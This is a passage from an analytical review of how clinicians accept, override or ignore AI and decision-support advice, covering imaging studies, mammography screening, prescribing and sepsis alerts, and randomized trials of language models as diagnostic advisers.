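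With the AI's help, the doctors made 1,171 correct diagnoses, but copying its answer every time would have given 1,235. Rejected advice explains only about half of this gap. Most of the rest comes from 33 assessments in which the doctor's first diagnosis was right and matched the AI's, but the second was wrong. Aversion does not explain these well, because the doctors were also abandoning their own earlier answer. Yi and colleagues attribute them to ordinary inconsistency between readings, which is plausible because the doctors spent a median of three seconds on each image.

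Yi and colleagues also suggest that automation bias may have led some professors to see disease in ears they had earlier judged free of it. This is unlikely as a general explanation, because in their data the AI had given the right answer in at least 13 of the 15 cases where professors changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

The doctors still improved, from 64% correct without the AI to 90% with it. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since everyone saw the images without the AI first. The test set also contained only images on which two otologists had agreed, which removed many of the hard cases. The same two had labelled the network's training images, so it may have done well partly by learning their habits.

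### The case for aversion among experts

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, found much more resistance. They asked 22 endoscopists to judge whether 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer, each showed cancer or its precursors. The endoscopists did this with and without an AI that laid a coloured heatmap over suspicious areas. In the 1,034 paired assessments the researchers tabulated, the AI was right 85% of the time, while the endoscopists were right 69% of the time without it and 74% with it.

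The researchers report that endoscopists disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. That figure understates the problem because its denominator includes the many cases in which the endoscopist was already right. In 240 cases, the AI was correct and the endoscopist's first answer was wrong. The endoscopist stayed wrong in 154 of them, or 64%.

In another 70 cases the endoscopist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the endoscopist kept the right answer in 50. Overall, endoscopists kept their own answer in 204 disagreements, and the AI was right in 154 of those, so q is about 0.75 and the net loss is 104 correct diagnoses. The endoscopists were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 36% of disagreements where it was right and 29% where it was wrong.

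By the definition used here, the endoscopists as a group showed algorithm aversion. Roser and colleagues suggest that experts in particular were averse, perhaps because they preferred their own expertise. The statistically significant result behind this claim concerns endoscopists who changed a right answer to a wrong one when the AI was also right. There were 11 such changes, five by the four experts and six by the 18 non-experts. These changes are hardly evidence that experts trusted their own judgment too much, since they involved dropping a correct opinion that the AI shared.

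A fairer test is how often each group kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. Experts did so in 41 of 57 cases (72%) and non-experts in 113 of 183 (62%). The difference is in the direction Roser and colleagues suggest, but it is small enough to be due to chance, particularly with only four experts. The experts also do not seem to have judged the AI better. When they kept their own view, the AI was right 76% of the time, compared with 75% for non-experts.

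The experts showed little sign of disliking the tool. They rated its usability higher than the non-experts did, at 85.6 against 73.5 out of 100, and the groups did not differ significantly in the overall experience they reported in the survey. When asked why they had disregarded the AI, endoscopists often could say only that it "did not feel right". The steadiness of the heatmap is one clue they might have used. The heatmap stayed on screen without flickering in 82% of the changes that corrected a mistake, but in only 38% of those that introduced one.

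### Experience and the value of advice

Other studies don't consistently show that senior doctors waste AI advice. In *Impact of interaction between an artificial intelligence endoscopic support system and endoscopists*, Mizutani, Tsuji and colleagues (2025) showed 500 stomach images to 14 expert and 12 less experienced endoscopists in Japan. With AI help, the experts found 84% of early cancers and other growths, up from 66%. The less experienced group gained only slightly more, going from 61% to 80%. The AI alone found 91%.

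AI advice also deserves less weight when the doctor is more senior. In a Singapore study of mammograms, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents, 63% of those with senior residents and 55% of those with consultants. If a junior resident always ignored the AI instead of always following it, the net loss in correct readings would equal about a third of the disagreements. For a consultant, it would be less than a tenth. So if consultants reject advice more often than juniors, that alone doesn't show that they are more averse to it.

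Doctors sometimes distinguish good advice from bad better than the endoscopists in the Barrett's study did. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists judged 504 colonoscopy videos with and without AI. The AI's advice influenced them more when it was correct (odds ratio 3.48) than when it was wrong (1.85), and endoscopists using the AI did better than either endoscopists or the AI alone. The researchers think the endoscopists were weighing their own reliability against the AI's on each lesion.

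### What image tests leave out

In all of these experiments the doctor and the AI worked from the same pictures, so the doctor had no extra information, which is the best reason to override. An ear specialist in a clinic knows whether the patient has a fever or has lost hearing, and an endoscopist can turn back and look at a patch from another angle. The participants had neither advantage, so they could improve on the AI's answer only by reading the image better than it did. Overrides in a clinic may be more accurate.

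As in the chest X-ray experiment, no patient depended on the answers. Test sets also contain far more disease than doctors usually see, and readers seem to flag more images as a result. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared two readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists flagged 34% of the images. In the test, other radiologists reading without AI flagged 59%. The test readers caught 84% of the cancers, compared with 64% in the original screening, but correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women, compared with 96%.

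An AI's alarm therefore arrives in a different setting in a real screening programme, where the radiologist expects nearly every woman to be healthy.

### An alert after the radiologist has decided

In Germany's breast screening programme for women aged 50 to 69, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied what happened when 12 screening sites added AI. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the AI.

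The AI's "safety net" stayed silent while the radiologist read the mammogram. If the radiologist judged it unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspect area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. Each alert shown is therefore a disagreement, recorded after the human had already formed an opinion. (Later experiments, discussed below, vary the order in which people see advice.)

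The AI rated 3,959 examinations in this group as highly suspicious, and the alert appeared in 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of those alerts, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of breast cancer. Radiologists appear to have taken the alerts seriously, since they spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with a safety-net rating, compared with 30 seconds on those the AI left unclassified.

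Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, although in some cases the second radiologist may have been suspicious anyway. The 1,156 rejected alerts are harder to judge because of the selective labels problem again: nobody examined these women further unless something else led to a recall. If, for example, missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall, rejecting the alerts does net harm when more than one in 21 of these women has cancer, or about 55 of the 1,156. Among the accepted alerts, 19% led to a cancer diagnosis, but the radiologists presumably accepted the more convincing ones.

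Some overrides in the other direction have known outcomes. The AI also tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal, but radiologists using it sent 8,032 of these to the conference, which recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. The normal tag was correct for almost 99% of the women recalled, and by the weighted test the recalls were worthwhile only if a missed cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as a needless recall. That ratio could be reasonable, since a recall may mean only another scan and just 82 of the women had a biopsy. Eisemann and colleagues also estimated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without AI, close to the 17.6% found in practice, and would have recalled 15% fewer women.

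Those comparisons with ordinary screening need some caution because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it to read examinations tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a synchronized zoom. The researchers adjusted statistically for this. Selection also affects the 48% acceptance rate, which comes from radiologists who had chosen to use the AI for those examinations.

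### A panel that trusted colleagues more

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial in which two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms independently. When any of them flagged a woman, a panel of radiologists met to decide whether to recall her. The researchers later grouped the panel's decisions by who had flagged the woman, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the results for 54,991 women. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

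| Who flagged the woman | Share the panel recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

When only the AI had flagged a woman, the panel recalled her about a third as often as when only one radiologist had. Among the women recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those flagged only by one radiologist. The panel seems to have demanded much stronger evidence when the suspicion came from the AI, and the researchers conclude that radiologists relied on the AI less than on a colleague. They warn that this may hide part of the benefit of AI in screening.

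The cancer rates are averages, however, so they don't show whether the panel should have recalled more women. Of every 1,000 women whom only the AI flagged, the panel recalled 46 and found ten cancers. It would have had to recall another 96 to match its recall rate for women flagged by a single radiologist. Perhaps the ten cancers were plain once the AI had flagged them, and the next 96 women's images showed nothing. But if those 96 women had cancer at the 3.4% rate seen after a lone radiologist's flag, recalling them would have found about three more cases. The researchers caution that the panel may have recalled fewer women after AI flags because the signs in the images were less obvious, rather than because it mistrusted the AI.

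A more recent German study gives a rough idea of what a panel more willing to recall women flagged only by AI would find. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 women. Subtracting the radiologists' results from the totals shows that the AI alone sent 861 women to the consensus meeting, which recalled 149 of them (17%) and found ten cancers. That is about 12 cancers per 1,000 women flagged, hardly more than Stockholm's ten, although the German panel recalled nearly four times as large a share. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two programmes used different software and thresholds and ten cancers are few, but it gives some reason to doubt that Stockholm's panel missed many cancers.

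It is also unclear how much women benefit from the extra detections. Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI found in the German study were invasive, and all nine had a profile typical of low-risk, slow-growing tumours. Lehnen and colleagues raise the possibility of overdiagnosis, which means finding and treating cancers that would never have caused trouble. The AI also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists caught, four of them of the aggressive triple-negative type. In PRAIM, 61 of the 204 cancers found after an accepted alert were still confined to the milk ducts, and some cancers of that kind never spread. Rejecting an alert for such a tumour is an error by the count used so far, but it may spare the woman an operation.

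Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better guide to the harm done by rejecting the AI's advice. PRAIM's researchers plan to look for them among the women whose alerts radiologists rejected, and the Stockholm team plans a similar analysis of its panel's decisions. Lund University has already reported results from MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial of AI-supported screening. After two years, there were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 with standard screening, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists in that trial saw the AI's output as they read the mammograms, and the totals do not distinguish cancers the AI missed from those it flagged but radiologists dismissed.

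## Hospital alerts: warnings that clinicians dismiss

In the image studies, doctors received advice about an image while they were examining it. Hospital alerts, by contrast, reach clinicians who are busy with something else. A doctor prescribing an antibiotic or opening a patient's record sees a warning she didn't ask for and must deal with it before continuing.

### From trigger to override

Most prescribing alerts follow fixed rules. When a doctor enters an order, software compares it with the patient's record and a database of known risks. It triggers an alert if, for example, the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug, already takes something that interacts with it, or has kidneys too weak for the dose. The hospital sets the threshold for a warning, such as how severe an interaction must be, and any order that reaches it opens a window that interrupts the doctor. The doctor can change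 the prescription or override the alert and continue, often after choosing a reason from a menu.

The most common reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before", according to Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The second reason may reflect something the clinician knows and the software doesn't take into account, such as that a patient with a recorded allergy took the same drug safely last year. Poly and colleagues found no confirmation that doctors who promised to monitor patients did so. Clinicians may also pick either reason because it is the quickest to click. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes two Saudi hospitals where the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients.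 Clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts, and for 37.7% there was no recorded reason.

Alerts that a patient is deteriorating are usually based on a risk score. Epic Systems, a US medical records software company, sells a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital sets its own threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert that prompts the clinician to consider treatment. Many hospitals let clinicians mute the alert for some hours.

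### How often overriding is appropriate

Clinicians override most prescribing alerts. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the published rates for drug interaction alerts alone and found a rate of 80%. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors also checked a set of overrides against patients' charts and judged whether each was appropriate. The table gives the lowest and highest results from the individual studies.

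| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Same or similar drug already prescribed | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for weak kidneys | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Doctors are usually right to override allergy and duplication alerts, but results for other types of alert vary too much to summarize in a single figure. In two intensive care studies by overlapping teams, reviewers judged 27% of overrides of kidney alerts to be appropriate in data from 2009–2011, and 87.5% in data from 2016–2017. The alerts, the doctors or the reviewers' criteria may have changed in between.

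Even clinicians who override alerts unusually often can have good reasons. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) picked the 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode drug-interaction alerts at the highest rates and sampled eight overrides from each. Reviewers judged 68% of the sampled overrides appropriate. These practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and clinicians there accepted 40% of the remaining ones.

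The share of overrides judged inappropriate roughly approximates q, the share in which the algorithm was right. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides* (2018), Wong, Amato and colleagues examined 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units and found 81.6% appropriate, which puts q at about 0.18. By the weighted test, those overrides did net harm only if rejecting a right alert is more than 4.4 times as bad as obeying a wrong one. Obeying a wrong alert can also do harm by depriving a patient of the best drug.

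Adverse drug events were concentrated among the inappropriate overrides. Wong, Amato and colleagues counted 16.5 actual or potential events per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. That is roughly 74 events after 450 inappropriate overrides and 55 after the other 2,000, so less than a fifth of the overrides preceded more than half of the events. The count includes potential events, in which a patient could have been injured, and a reviewer who thinks an override is dangerous may be more likely to see potential harm in it. An earlier retrospective study by some of the same researchers identified only seven adverse events among more than 47,000 overridden alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), though a count from old records misses any injury that nobody wrote down.

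It is hard to say whether patients would do better if doctors obeyed more of these alerts. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* found eight studies with a control group in a search covering 1990 to the end of 2024.

### Why most sepsis alerts are false

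Sepsis is much more dangerous than a typical drug interaction, but most sepsis alerts are also false, because few patients develop it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals near Boston. Clinicians did not see the model's scores. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospital stays (3.3%).

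At a threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis, which is 650. It also flagged 12.4% of the 30,902 stays without sepsis, or about 3,830. The positive predictive value is therefore

650 / (650 + 3,830) = 14.5%.

Greater sensitivity alone would not make the alerts much more reliable. If the model had caught all 1,049 sepsis cases with the same rate of false alarms, only 21% of its flags would have been correct. If it still caught 650 cases, it could flag no more than 2.1% of the stays without sepsis for half its flags to be correct.

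A single alert is even less likely to be correct. The figures above count each hospital stay once, by its highest score, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. It did in about 4% of cases, which means about 24 false alerts for every true one.

By the weighted test, dismissing all such alerts does net harm if dismissing a true one is more than 24 times as bad as responding to a false one. That could easily be the case if responding means spending a minute with the patient's chart, but it is less obvious if responding means giving a course of strong antibiotics. A doctor can therefore be right to want more evidence than the alert before treating the patient, and still be wrong to close the alert without reading it.

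Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which was less accurate than the updated one. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients, in which the first version caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its flags were correct. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems, with each version set to catch 60% of cases. Between 7% and 14% of the old version's flags were correct, compared with between 13% and 26% of the new version's. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the old version.

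The first version also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could flag a patient whom a doctor was already treating for infection. Even when such an alert is correct, it can be useless, and a doctor loses nothing by dismissing it.

### When dismissal becomes a habit

A clinician who rightly dismisses nine alerts may dismiss the tenth without reading it. This is called alert fatigue, and people often infer it from high override rates alone. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue. That review counted alerts, which are the supposed cause of the fatigue.

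Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue would lead clinicians to override all types of alert at similar rates, but that override rates often differ by type. In one outpatient study, clinicians overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts and 77% of allergy alerts. Reviewers judged only 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. These clinicians seem to have been choosing which alerts to override, but choosing badly. If so, making the severity of an interaction clearer might help them more than showing fewer alerts. Ray and colleagues propose diagnosing fatigue by a sustained fall in appropriate responses compared with the same clinicians' earlier behaviour.

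The best evidence that fatigue carries over to useful alerts comes from *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022). The study followed a single alert, which appeared when a patient had screened positive for depression, across 55,649 visits to 418 physicians. The quarter of physicians who had seen the most alerts of all kinds over the previous 90 days had 62% lower odds of responding to it than the quarter who had seen the fewest. The study adjusted for differences between physicians and between patients, but it was observational, and physicians who receive many alerts may differ in other ways.

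Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the possible causes of alert fatigue using records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Each clinician typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, for things such as vaccines and screening, and about 1,000 drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw in a year made no difference, and their acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

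These results suggest that cutting repeated reminders would do more good than giving clinicians fewer patients. But some of the drop in acceptance may be sensible, because a fifth reminder in one visit is probably less urgent than the first, and a repeat concerns something the clinician has already considered. Overload alone also doesn't easily explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders.

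Clinicians can also dismiss an alert because it appears at a bad time. In an interview reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician described opening a chart for a specific purpose and seeing an alert about the patient's resuscitation status. The clinician might have acted on the alert an hour later, but dismissed it because "updating the resuscitation right then is not a priority".

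Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend some form of muting to reduce the number of alerts from Epic's sepsis model. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often have an early false alert, and the silence that follows can suppress a later true one.

### Whether answering a sepsis alert saves lives

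A prompt response should matter more for sepsis alerts than for most drug alerts, because early antibiotics and fluids are associated with lower mortality. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five US hospitals whom an alert system called TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

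Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, which could bias the comparison. They may have confirmed quickly when a fever and falling blood pressure made infection obvious, and hesitated when a patient's failing organs had another likely cause, such as advanced cancer. Patients in the second group might die more often however fast anyone responded. A ward with enough staff to answer alerts promptly probably gives better care in other ways too. The bias could also run the other way, if clinicians hurried to the sickest patients. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the records. A trial that randomized which high scores produce an alert would avoid the problem.

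A similar problem affects claims that the software detects sepsis before doctors do. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. But clinicians at these hospitals were receiving the alerts, and some may have placed those orders because of them.

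Another approach is to remove the opportunity to dismiss the alert. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarizes an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically calls the hospital's rapid response team when a patient seems to be deteriorating. The team attended more patients, and fewer inpatients died. We would expect this if dismissed alerts had been leading to deaths, but other changes in care could also explain the association. The extra calls also take the team's time, and the team now has to deal with false alarms that other clinicians could have dismissed.

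### An accurate tool that doctors stopped opening

Some tools don't interrupt clinicians, who can ignore them by not opening them. SHAKED, a system built on several large language models, gave doctors in a busy emergency department suggestions on request. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, that followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events.

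Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift reduced a doctor's odds of opening it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance four hours later. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations finished about nine minutes sooner in the unit with the tool, but that difference could be due to chance.

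Workload or tiredness explains the decline within a shift better than distrust does. A doctor who had lost faith in the tool by the afternoon would be unlikely to regain it by the next morning. The doctors also received few bad suggestions that might have put them off, unlike the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, who had watched a model make errors. Their odds of opening the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were judging when it was worth their time. Ancker and colleagues' finding that workload made no difference does not contradict this, because they counted patients per year, which would not show changes in workload within a shift.

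The decline over the four weeks needs another explanation, because shifts presumably did not get longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned that the suggestions, though sound, seldom told them anything new. Distrust could also have contributed. If the extra effort was the main obstacle, use should recover when the same suggestions appear in the patient's record instead of in a separate tool.

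A doctor who never opens the tool has not overridden it, and nobody knows how often the unread suggestions would have changed a decision. Another trial suggests that they might almost never have done so. In MARS-ED, researchers in Maastricht randomly assigned emergency patients to care with or without a machine-learning risk score. Doctors saw the score after making their own assessment and a preliminary plan. ReachMD reports that the score separated patients by risk well, with an AUC of 0.84, but changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients. This result need not indicate aversion, because the score estimated how ill patients were without recommending treatment, and doctors who had just examined them may already have known how ill they were.

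### Ignoring a guideline that doesn't interrupt

Interruptions and lack of time are not the whole problem, because doctors can depart even from a simple rule that they have time to apply. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) examines such a rule for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Blood thinners prevent many of these strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding. Guidelines based the decision on a score called CHADS2, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke.

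Doctors in the US veterans' health system often departed from the guidelines on blood thinners. To find out whether they had good reason, researchers used data from randomized trials to estimate how much different kinds of patients benefit from the drugs. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the departures.

Alert fatigue cannot explain this, since the guideline did not depend on repeated pop-up warnings. The doctors may have known things that the data did not capture, such as a patient's history of falls or dislike of regular blood tests. But such facts would have to be both common and important to justify so many departures from the guideline. A doctor can also easily give more weight to a risk of bleeding that she has seen herself than to a stroke that the treatment would have prevented.

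## Language models as diagnostic advisers: from ignored to followed

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can advise on almost any case a doctor can describe in writing. They give reasons for their answers, and the doctor can question them. They therefore lack some of the drawbacks of earlier tools, which gave a bare probability or an unrequested warning. But an early randomized trial found that doctors gained very little from having access to one.

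### A chatbot that outscored its users

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then named the most likely one and up to three next steps, such as tests. The graders did not know which group an answer came from.

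The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference of 2 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and its median score was 92%.

That gap does not mean GPT-4 was that much better at naming the disease, because only two of the 19 points available for each case were for the final diagnosis, while 12 were for listing findings for and against the three diagnoses. A physician who named the right disease but wrote brief notes lost points that a chatbot could easily earn, since it produces long answers in seconds. The model's score also came from only 18 answers, three for each case. On the final diagnosis, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, though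 this could be due to chance.

Still, physicians with GPT-4 could have scored higher by copying its answers. All 22 whose chat records survived had used it, so they had not simply left it unopened.

The physicians may have been too unfamiliar with GPT-4. Of the 25 in the GPT-4 group, 16 had used such tools less than once a month or never. GPT-4 added about 5 points to the scores of more frequent users and nothing to the scores of the rest, but the groups were too small for the difference to mean much. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a later trial with 60 doctors who had all received AI training. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, and those without one scored 42.6%. The gain was far larger than in Goh and colleagues' earlier trial, but the later trial did not test whether training caused it, because everyone had been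 trained. The doctors without AI also scored much lower than the physicians in the earlier trial, which left more room for improvement.

Goh and colleagues emphasize poor prompting. A physician who asks a chatbot one narrow question gives it less information than a researcher who pastes in the whole case. If this was the main problem, the physicians never received good advice to reject.

A third explanation is that physicians saw the right diagnosis and dismissed it because it contradicted their first impression. Only this explanation would be algorithm aversion. The trial can't test it because the physicians did not record an opinion before consulting GPT-4, so there is no way to identify the cases where they disagreed with it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that all of these explanations remain hypotheses.

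The type of task may matter too. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. With GPT-4, they scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

### Putting both opinions side by side

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether a better way for physicians and AI to work together would help. They used the same cases, scoring and model (GPT-4) as Goh and colleagues, but instructed the model to reason jointly with the physician. The physician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then produced a table of their agreements and disagreements, with a short critique of every diagnosis, and the physician could discuss it with the AI before giving a final answer.

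The trial randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% on average and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. With conventional resources alone, the average was 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it.

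The 75% baseline came from the first answers of physicians in the second-opinion group. Their 7-point gain therefore includes any improvement they would have made by looking at the case again without the AI. Seeing the AI's analysis also made some answers worse. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in this group rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

These results fit the prompting explanation for the earlier trial, because physicians now pasted the whole case into the system. But they were also more used to such tools, with 39% using them at least weekly, compared with 16% in the trial by Goh and colleagues. Physicians were not randomly assigned to the new system or to ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show which change mattered.

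The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it seemed. Its list contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had already seen them, and in 3% when it had worked from the case alone. It had been told to ignore the physician's answers but sometimes followed them anyway. A physician who takes such agreement as confirmation counts her own opinion twice, much as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment double-counted shared evidence. The copying also hides disagreements that could have helped her correct a mistake.

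### Half of the corrections refused

A trial with a newer model recorded those disagreements. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) asked 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases. Doctors in the AI group listed up to three diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise their list. Their final list included the right disease in 57.5% of assessments, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI. GPT-5 alone was accurate in 77.1%.

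In 178 assessments, the doctor's first list was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Since they could list three diagnoses, they could have included GPT-5's suggestion and still kept their own favourite.

Wrong advice seems to have done little harm. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. That rate may be misleadingly low, because the 69 appear to include answers where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor. But even if the other 68 were all sensible rejections of wrong advice, rejecting GPT-5's suggestions would have saved 68 correct answers and lost 93, a net loss of 25. The true net loss can only be larger, so these doctors gave GPT-5 less weight than its accuracy warranted.

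Some of the AI group's first answers may have been hasty. Before seeing the suggestion, the group was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors who knew they would get no help. Even so, a doctor who has put little effort into an answer has more reason to abandon it.

### Wrong labels that doctors kept following

The same readiness to rely on AI can be harmful if the AI is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 physicians decided whether to give an unproven drug to imaginary patients with an invented disease. Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time, and learned immediately after each decision whether the patient recovered. An "AI" had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive.

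The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. After the last patient, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for patients with each label from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
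|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "less sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |

On average, a physician in the first experiment left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. The drug would have raised each one's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the label led to six or seven fewer recoveries. The physicians could have discovered this, since the "less sensitive" patients they did treat recovered as often as the others. Physicians in the second experiment also failed to notice that the drug did nothing. In the first experiment, how often physicians treated patients did not vary significantly with how reliable they thought the AI was.

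This seems to contradict Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lost confidence in a model after watching it make mistakes, but the two groups received different feedback. Dietvorst's participants saw each forecast beside the true answer, so every error was obvious. The physicians saw only individual recoveries, and no single recovery proves a label wrong. To detect the error, they had to compare recovery rates across patients with different labels and treatments, but they treated so many of the "highly sensitive" patients that few untreated ones remained for comparison. Whether people abandon a flawed algorithm may depend on whether they can see its individual mistakes or have to infer them from statistics.

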